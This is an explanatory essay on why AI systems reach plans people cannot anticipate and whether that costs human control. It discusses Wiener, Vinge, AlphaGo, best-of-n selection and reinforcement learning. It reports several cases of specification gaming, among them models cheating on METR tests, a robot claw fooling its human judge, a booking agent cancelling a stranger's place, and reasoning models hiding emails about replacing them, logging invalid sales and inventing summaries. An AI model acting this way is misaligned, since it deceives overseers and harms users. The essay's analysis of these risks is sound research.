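# Why AI systems may pursue goals in ways people cannot anticipate or follow, and what this means for human control

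## The worry and the steps of the argument

An AI system that plans chooses what to do by comparing the outcomes of different courses of action. If it compares enough of them, it may settle on one that no person would have thought of, and perhaps one that no person can assess. Since at least 1960, writers on automation have worried that people who cannot anticipate or follow a machine's methods may be unable to stop it from reaching its goal in a way they would reject. This worry combines claims about search, prediction, understanding and control, and evidence for one claim often does not support the next.

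### Goals, plans and search

Suppose Anna asks a software agent to get her a place in a Tuesday evening pottery class, but the class is full. A goal is the outcome the agent is meant to bring about, in this case Anna's name on the class list. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to achieve the goal. The agent could put her on the waiting list, write to the teacher, reload the booking page every ten seconds until somebody cancels, or find the same class at the studio's other branch, with three places left. It could also discover that the booking form lets anyone who enters a booking number cancel that booking, then cancel a stranger's place and take it for Anna.

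A planner is a system that chooses actions by comparing where different courses of action would lead. It searches by generating many candidate actions or plans, scoring them and keeping the best. Its solution space is the set of all plans open to it for a given goal, including those nobody has thought of. This space grows very quickly with the length of the plan. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans (10⁶) and a hundred billion billion twenty-step plans (10²⁰). Most are useless, and no planner examines them all. Anna had perhaps three plans in mind when she gave the instruction. If the score counts only the chance that she ends up on the list, the planner will prefer taking a stranger's place, which is certain to work, to joining a waiting list, which works one time in five. Anna would have ruled out taking someone's place if she had thought of it.

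Most agents now in use run on language models, systems that learn to continue text, and they plan less tidily than this. Developers put the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a web browser and runs it in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and names an action. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result as text. The model reads it, writes more and tries again. Anna's agent would try the booking page, find the class full, note that waiting lists are slow, and look at how the form works, without drawing up a table of plans and scores. This is still search in a loose sense, but the agent considers only a few plans at once and evaluates them in prose. Much of the search also happened earlier, during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

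AI models depend on their written reasoning, or chain of thought, for much of what they can do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports tests of models on 43 benchmarks without any chain of thought. Without it, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes.

Agents complete much longer tasks when they can write out their working and use tools. The usual measure comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success to the time the humans took (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty, and an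 agent may finish the same task several times faster than a person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very rough. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that many of the human times for those are guesses. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers counted runs in which the model cheated, for instance by planting code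 in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

METR's newest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Everyday work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same day, examines real tasks inside two AI companies and finds that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, where the critique adjusted the figure upward. On METR's chart, the 80% figure for Claude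 Mythos Preview is 4 hours. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may finish up to ten times faster. The booking agent's task would take a person a few minutes, so it falls within even the low figures.

### Three properties that come apart

Being unable to predict an AI system, being unable to understand it and being unable to stop it are three different problems, but discussions of AI often confuse them. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even when people know its goals. He adds that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but not identical to it. Whether people can control such a system is a separate question.

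Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was unpredictable, but people could still understand and control it. Its developers could not say which move it would make next; according to Yampolskiy, they could predict only that it would try to win. However, they had written the rule it used to compare positions, chess players could study its moves afterwards, and an operator could have ended the game at any moment.

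People can predict and control a system without understanding it. For example, a hospital's scheduling program might produce the same staff rota every Monday for a year. The ward manager would know what next Monday's rota will be, and she could overwrite it by hand if a nurse fell ill, but she would have no idea why the program produces that rota rather than one of the thousands of others that satisfy the rules.

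The third property can also occur on its own. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who nearly drowns after making a broom carry water while his master is away. The boy knows what the broom is doing and what it will do next, but he doesn't know the spell that stops it. Wiener's other example is a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

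Anna did not foresee that her agent would cancel a stranger's booking, though she would understand the trick in seconds if somebody described it to her. She could prevent it only if she heard of it before the agent submitted the form. Oversight means that people, or tools acting for them, judge what a system does and can correct it. It failed in Anna's case, but she has not yet lost control of the agent. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and Anna can still switch the agent off and ring the studio to apologise.

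### The argument

Set out in order, the reasoning from clever plans to loss of control has five steps.

1. Search reaches plans that lie outside human thought.
2. People therefore cannot foresee which plan a system will choose.
3. Some of these plans people cannot understand even when they see them.
4. So people cannot reliably judge whether such a plan is acceptable.
5. So people lose control of the system.

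Steps 1 and 3 involve two terms from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Cognitive uncontainability means that people cannot imagine or search all the options open to a system in some domain. Strong cognitive uncontainability means that people would not recognise the system's plan as one that works even if they saw it in advance. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers' description of options that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". Anna's agent is at most uncontainable in the weaker sense. The strong sense requires something more, such as a plan that depends on facts the system has and people lack.

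None of the steps follows from the one before by logic alone. Even if step 2 is true, people can still predict a good deal, because someone who cannot name a planner's next action may still be confident of the result it will reach (this is called Vingean uncertainty). Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because surprise can be brief. Go professionals did not expect Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, but they could study it once it was on the board. The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that people judge a plan by understanding it, but they judge many things by testing the outcome. Anna can check the class list, for example, though checking outcomes has a weakness, since she would learn nothing about the stranger from it. Finally, strong uncontainability concerns whether people can see that a plan would *work*, which is different from seeing that it would do harm, and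 a person might see either one and miss the other.

The last step is the biggest leap. Someone who cannot judge a plan can still refuse it, forgoing whatever good it would have done, provided that she knows the plan exists and her refusal takes effect. Some philosophers would not consider a working veto enough, because they define meaningful human control as also requiring that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that some person can answer for what it does. Yampolskiy stops well short of step 5. He concludes that unpredictability rules out completely safe AI, but that people can still work towards safer AI because some predictions remain possible.

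### Wiener and Vinge

Wiener rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always remain subject to its maker. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. Its programmer chose the factors it considered, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and the program adjusted the weight of each factor by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the programmer, with tactics that Wiener described as possibly "quite unforeseen". He inferred that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. The checkers example does not support a conclusion that strong. The programmer could no longer foresee the program's moves, and it beat him, but he could still turn the machine off, and no move on the board could affect that.

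Wiener's better argument is about time. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished. Control depends on feedback, because a person needs information to know when to act. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may have a working off switch and still go bankrupt, because he learns about the unsold bottles six months after he should have stopped production. This argument supports step 5 without relying on step 3, because people cannot control a plan that takes an hour and cannot be undone if they need a week to understand it. For such cases, Wiener advised making quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one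 people really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) extended the idea from particular machines to the whole future. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported that other writers in the genre had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could no longer work out what would happen next once a story contained minds greater than human. The essay also described the arrival of such minds as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and Vinge offered an argument connecting this claim about control to the one about prediction.

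The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and Vinge thought that over several such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. The thought experiment is persuasive, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on advice they have not had time to examine. Neither assumption follows from the wall across the future. The difficulty is also the one Wiener raised about speed, since masters with enough time could have understood the advice. Vinge called a human mind that runs very fast weakly superhuman. He distinguished this from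 strong superhumanity, which is a difference in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Only a strongly superhuman mind would make step 3 true no matter how long people had to think.

Vinge's objection to built-in rules was economic. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would favour machines without them. People could then lose control even if every plan were easy to understand. Vinge also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine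 would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

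## How search reaches plans that people do not think of

Board games are a good test of the claim that search finds plans people do not think of. The rules define exactly which plans are possible, a program can easily play millions of practice games, and the winner is clear. Generations of players have also written down which moves they consider sensible, so it is easy to spot when a program departs from human habit.

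### More sequences than anyone can examine

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the typical number of legal moves per turn as about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Ten moves, counting both players', can therefore be played in 35¹⁰ ways in chess, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, and 250¹⁰ ways in Go, or about 10²⁴. A computer that examined a billion of these sequences a second would take about a month to finish the chess sequences and 30 million years to finish the Go sequences. Whole games are far longer, at about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

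People ignore nearly all the possible plans. A Go player learns from teachers and old games which shapes are worth considering, then works out in depth where a few moves lead. These habits save her a lot of work, but they also make her miss good moves that look bad. A program that narrows the options differently will sometimes consider moves she leaves out.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, Google's AI company, designed AlphaGo to narrow the search in two ways. A policy network proposes moves, so the program can focus on a few at each turn. A value network scores positions, so the program does not have to play every sequence of moves to the end of the game. Both are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts.

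The developers first trained the policy network to imitate people. They showed it 30 million positions from an internet Go server and adjusted it until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The network outputs a probability for every legal move.

They then made a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training made the moves from won games more likely. This changed what the network proposed, because it was now trained to win rather than to predict a person's next move. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Training also replaced much of the need to search during a game. Without looking ahead at all, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that runs 100,000 simulations before each move.

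To build the value network, Silver and colleagues had the self-play copy play about 30 million games against itself. They took one position from each game and trained the network to predict the winner from that position.

During a match, AlphaGo combines the networks by tree search. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and works down a growing tree of possible continuations. At every position s, the simulation takes the move a with the largest value of

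Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and Q is the average score of the positions they reached. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one very fast game played from there to the end. It then updates Q and N for each move along the way. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

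The formula explains how the search can come to choose an unlikely move. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 50% and another 0.01%, and the two have the same average score. The search will try the likelier move about 5,000 times before that move's bonus shrinks to the size of the other's. It will then try the unlikely move. If the positions that follow score well, the move's Q rises and the search keeps returning to it.

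In matches, the developers took P from the network that imitated people, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. The imitator worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play copy concentrated on the single best one. The proposals in this version were therefore largely human, and the departures from human play came from the search and from scores that self-play had shaped. In its 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so it wasn't relying on brute force.

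### Move 37 and Move 78

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles. On the 37th move of the second game it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn from childhood to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The stone later joined a formation in the middle of the board that won the game.

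*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour from the researchers and experts who saw it happen. In the paper, David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that AlphaGo's move shocked Go players so much that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot watched from DeepMind's London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program was narrating the match. The colleague paused, then spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. The group spent another hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be. They had helped to build the system, but they could neither predict the move nor immediately explain it.

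Google DeepMind's own account of the matches, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance that a human player would choose Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought the program was a calculating machine, but he said the move persuaded him that it was creative.

Two games later, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind also gives odds of 1 in 10,000. Move 78, which players nicknamed "God's Touch", helped him win the fourth game, but he lost the match 4–1.

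Move 78 shows that people can find moves with odds of 1 in 10,000. Any professional could also have considered Move 37, which was one of a few hundred legal moves, all visible on the board. Players had no reason to consider it, because it broke a rule they trusted and they couldn't see far enough ahead to know that the rule should be broken. The episode is good evidence that search reaches plans people do not think of, but much weaker evidence that it reaches plans people *cannot* think of. The size of the game is enough to produce cognitive uncontainability in the weaker sense, in which people do not think of the plan but could have.

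### Discarded habits in Go, poker and Diplomacy

AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned from self-play without human games, gives more systematic evidence than a single move, which might be a fluke. Go players have spent many centuries refining joseki, standard sequences for the corners of the board. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the human joseki during its 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people did not know. Top players have since adopted these new sequences. Because AlphaGo Zero had already found the human joseki, its departure from them cannot be explained by a failure to discover them.

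Poker adds hidden cards. In 2017 Libratus, a program developed by a team under Noam Brown, beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em. Brown explains that with $100 in the pot, a professional would usually bet between $25 and $100, and perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A player holding the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes wondering whether the program had the best hand or nothing. The professionals lost even though they received a log at the end of each day of every hand Libratus had held, which poker players don't normally get.

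Professional poker players knew that huge bets were legal but avoided them because they associated such bets with bad players, who often go all in for no reason. This rule of thumb was sound for the players they had watched, but it also ruled out a strategy that works when a player picks the right moments and mixes strong hands with bluffs. Huge bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

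In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command European powers before the First World War and succeed largely through alliances. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version that forbids players to talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on a related Meta program, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus, playing Germany, built fleets and sent them to Scandinavia, whereas people play Germany as a land power. The fleets could not defend Germany, so the plan would fail if France attacked from the west. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a naval Germany was no threat to them. In another game Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

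Zijlstra thinks experienced players could probably raise their average results by copying the German opening, but he does not play it in full himself because he hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise do well. Dharna and colleagues explain this kind of difference by saying that reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most on average, whereas people give extra weight to the worst that could happen and keep a margin of safety. If one plan scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and another always scores 4, a system that maximises its average score takes the first, which averages 5, but many people would take the second. People therefore do not usually choose some of the plans that machines use, even when they can see the same options, because they want something slightly different.

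The collection cannot show how often search produces such surprises, because its editors chose cases that were surprising. It also includes cases in which search found strategies that people already knew. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, learning programs rediscovered tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects. Others found a form of extortion that theorists had described only within the previous 15 years. These were small systems playing a simple game, so a system does not have to be large to find an idea that people were slow to discover.

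### What selection does to rare plans

Selection turns a rare plan into one that a system regularly uses. Suppose that the language model behind Anna's booking agent generates a plan to cancel a stranger's booking once in every 10,000 plans, and that the agent's score ranks this plan above all others. If the agent generates one plan and follows it, Anna will almost certainly never see this happen. If it generates n plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks the cancellation is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. That is 1% for 100 plans and 63% for 10,000, even though the chance that the model generates the cancellation on any single try is still 1 in 10,000.

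Engineers call this procedure best-of-n sampling, and they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far it moves a system from its starting behaviour. The divergence, measured in nats, is the average of ln(q/p) over the answers that selection produces, where p is an answer's starting probability and q is its probability after selection. A divergence of zero means that selection has changed nothing, and a divergence of 2.3 nats means that the chosen answers are typically about ten times as likely as they were before selection.

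For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank. The rank of the best of n answers has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. Averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives this bound.

| Plans sampled (n) | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 plan appears | Largest possible divergence, in nats | Typical increase in probability at that divergence |
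|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.84 | 6 times |
| 100 | 1% | 3.62 | 37 times |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.91 | 370 times |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.21 | 3,700 times |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to the actual divergence when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice among the n samples, which is common for long texts.

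The formula does not depend on what the score rewards, so by this measure selecting for kindness moves a model as far as selecting equally hard for cruelty, provided there are no ties. The divergence measures how strongly selection changes the model's answers, but not in which direction, or whether the chosen plans are good or new to people. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so it can never produce an answer that the model had no chance of giving.

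### Training on checkable results

Reinforcement learning makes the effects of selection permanent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use for mathematics and programming, the model writes many attempts at a problem and a program checks each result. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, shows the model a worked solution and trains it to reproduce that solution, so a correct answer reached another way counts as an error. When training instead rewards results that can be checked, the model can explore different lines of reasoning without being tied to a single reference solution, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Language models start from human text, just as AlphaGo started from human games, but a reward for correct answers does nothing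 to keep their reasoning close to the way people write. This freedom also lets a model score well in ways its developers never intended.

In GRPO, a widely used training recipe, a rare success influences training far more than any one of the failures around it. The model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt receives an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26.

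Developers can train a model to earn reward while penalizing it for moving away from the original model. According to Beirami and colleagues, the ideal trained model under this trade-off multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, a correct answer that the original model gave once in 10,000 attempts would come up 69% of the time. An answer with an original probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

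### Do language models only recombine human text?

A serious objection based on that zero is that Go programs explore a game from its rules, while a language model learns from what people have written, and further training can only bring out and rearrange what it absorbed. If so, its plans would be human plans in new combinations.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. It used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the trained models did better, but as k grew into the tens and hundreds, the original models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128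 before training than after it. The paper concluded that training made good solutions easier to draw out of the model but narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current training methods mainly preserve the solutions the original model could already produce rather than adding new ones.

Pass@k can overstate the original models' reasoning ability, because a model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that training helps at every k. This weakens Yue and colleagues' case but does not overturn it. They had checked some reasoning by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very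 hard problems that the original model got right. They also found that the original models overtook the trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests.

A better test uses problems for which no human solutions exist. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language, which no model could have seen before, for Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a small model from the Qwen series solved nothing in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO also failed, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, and there are none when every attempt fails. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more training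 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The result is hard to explain as better retrieval of human solutions, although 128 failures do not prove that the starting probability was zero. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would also be expected to fail all 128. In a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but they still did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball's path repeat.

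*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests why experiments have produced conflicting results. It found that reinforcement learning can build new combinations of skills if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies the model's existing abilities. In one test, a small Llama model that learned the components and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning scored 37% on unfamiliar problems, compared with 10% for a version that had studied worked examples of the combinations.

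Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same barrier as Yue's team and a way past it. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, plain reinforcement learning lowered the share of competition mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then looked for problems at the edge of each model's ability and, in each of three rounds, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the original models. The teacher's solutions supplied the missing ideas, so this result partly supports the objection. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the results may not apply to larger models.

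Evidence about the leading models comes mostly from mathematics, and it is less controlled. In September 2026 the mathematician Tom Verhoeff asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prove a 1965 conjecture about arranging coloured objects. He had already proved it with AI help in about 150 pages, but he did not show the model that proof. According to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), the model produced two new core ideas within hours and a proof of fewer than 30 pages. It divided the arrangements into blocks and then connected the blocks. Verhoeff had not found this approach in years of work, but splitting a problem into blocks is an old technique, so a defender of the objection could call the proof a clever recombination. In November an Anthropic mathematician and Claude produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic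 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that, because of the proof's length and rough state, it is not yet clear whether it contains new ideas.

Even if the objection is entirely correct, a model's plans can still go beyond what people have thought of. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can arrange five of them in 10¹⁵ ways, and will try very few. A plan can also surprise people even if the original model was able to produce it. A solution that the original model finds in 1% of its attempts will appear in 92% of batches of 256 attempts, so it counts under pass@256 as something the model could already do. But a user who asks once will rarely see it until training makes it the usual answer. If the objection is correct, developers could discover many of a trained model's later plans by sampling the original model often enough, though they would still have to recognise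 the important ones among thousands of others.

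## How pursuing a goal leads to means nobody intended

AlphaGo's Move 37 was surprising but harmless, because people wanted the system only to win and it could only place stones. Outside Go, people want many things at once but tell a system about only one or two. They leave the rest unsaid, often because the people they asked in the past didn't need to be told.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose Anna asks her AI agent for the cheapest journey from Leeds to Lisbon that arrives by noon on Saturday. The agent scores each journey by its price. Anna hasn't mentioned that she would like to sleep on the way, or that she won't lie about her age or use her neighbour's discount card. Suppose also that 499 of every 500 journeys the agent can generate are acceptable to her, with prices spread evenly between £90 and £400. The other one costs less than £90 because it involves something she would refuse.

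If the agent compares ten journeys, there is a 98% chance that Anna would accept all of them, and the cheapest will cost about £118 on average. If it compares 10,000, about 20 will be objectionable, and the chance that none are is about two in a billion. The agent will therefore almost certainly pick an objectionable journey, such as one on a child's ticket for £31. The cheapest acceptable journey among the 10,000 costs about £90, only £28 less than the cheapest of the ten, and the agent can save more only by sacrificing something Anna cared about but did not mention.

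This result depends on the objectionable journeys being cheap. If Anna disliked an airline whose prices were typical, her chance of ending up on it would stay the same however many journeys the agent compared. A wider search makes matters worse only where sacrificing something left out of the goal improves the score. That is common, because honesty, rest and respect for other people's property usually make a goal harder to reach, which is why people make rules to protect them.

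Anna could forbid children's tickets, but the agent would then pick the cheapest of the other objectionable journeys. To rule these out, she would have to list every kind of objectionable journey in advance, including kinds she has never thought of, which a wide search is good at finding. She could also rely on what the agent knows about people. A language model could probably name most of Anna's objections if she asked, but that knowledge helps her only if it affects which journey the agent picks.

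### Flawed scores and leaky environments

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated objective in ways its designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues divide the cases in their collection into two overlapping groups. In the first, the score is flawed, so a system can earn points within the rules while missing their purpose. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment, meaning everything the system can act on, has a bug or a missing restriction that lets the system skip the task. If Anna's agent put her on coaches for 60 hours to save £5, the fault would lie in a score that counts only money. If a website sold her a child's ticket without asking for a date of birth, the fault would lie in the environment. Designers can fix a flawed score by changing what earns points, and a flawed environment by repairing the bug or adding a restriction.

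Researchers who trained programs to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II found that the programs earned rewards in two ways nobody intended. In some experiments, the researchers gave points for damaging enemy units and their shields, some of which regenerate. The programs learned to spare enemies they could have destroyed, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. In experiments without points for damage, rewards rose as the researchers had hoped, but when they watched the battles, they saw that the programs had learned to leave the area in which they controlled the units. The game's built-in player then took over and did the fighting.

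Using a person's judgment as the score can also reward unintended behaviour, even though people notice things that they would not think to write down. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a robot claw and chose the clip that came closer to grasping an object, and training rewarded the behaviour in the chosen clips. The camera showed the scene from a single angle, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold the object when it was not touching it. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot represented the viewer. Training rewarded these positions because the viewer could not tell them apart from real grasps. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the viewer judge depth. The behaviour is simple to understand once somebody points it out, so human judgment can fail as a score even when people are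 able to understand what the system is doing.

A more powerful search can also find a loophole that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one benchmark task is to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. A team trained a program to explore the game by rewarding it for what a language model rated as progress. The program reached the Oracle in 40% of its games, far more than earlier methods, but the researchers then found that it had never left the first level. It had found and eaten a yellow mould, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so the monsters on the screen kept changing appearance. Eventually a monster next to the character looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program recorded a success. Earlier programs had trained in the same environment without finding this loophole. The researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored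 further. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the arithmetic of Anna's journey.

Leaving something out of the score can strain physical equipment. DeepMind and Swiss plasma physicists trained a program to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. The program kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible, but it used coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had predicted or forbidden this, because no engineer who knew the reactor would have used those coils that way. The physicists still quickly understood what the program had done and asked the team not to do it again. The team kept control by removing the coils from the program's options and retraining it, which produced stable plasma without the strain.

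Dharna and colleagues wrote their collection as a sequel to a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and others that focused on evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms repeatedly copy programs with random changes and keep the ones that do best. In one case from the earlier collection, researchers tried to block mutations that made simulated organisms replicate faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded those that out-replicated their parents. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating during the test. The organisms were short computer programs that could not reason about a test, so selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate deception.

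### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Most of the collected cases involve programs that had no information about what people consider cheating, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests how much this helps. It counts an action as gaming if the action scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it.

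The researchers built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, the model handles customer service for a software company and must end each chat with a link where the customer can rate it. Other language models play a friendly customer and an abusive one, and the researchers measure how much more often the model leaves out the link for the abusive customer. In another, the model sorts a user's email, including a colleague's suggestion to switch to a better email assistant. The researchers compare how often the model hides this message with how often it hides a similar one about replacing an assistant for the chat program Slack. In a third, the model is a sales agent that cannot reach its quota honestly and has chances to record invalid sales, such as one that belongs to somebody else.

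In the data-entry setting, the file describing one task is empty, and the checking program checks only that the answer has the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and made up a summary of a nonexistent article. Two other settings use programming problems, easy in one and hard in the other, with a test whose expected output is wrong, so a model can pass every test only by writing incorrect code. The last two settings use multiple-choice questions in which a wrong or harmful answer earns the most points. These two are the least convincing, because a model told which answer scores best might reasonably take this as an instruction.

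Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether training causes the behaviour by comparing four openly available models with versions that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The further-trained version gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a 32% rise would take a model from 25 cases in 100 to 33. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already learned from examples written by trained reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

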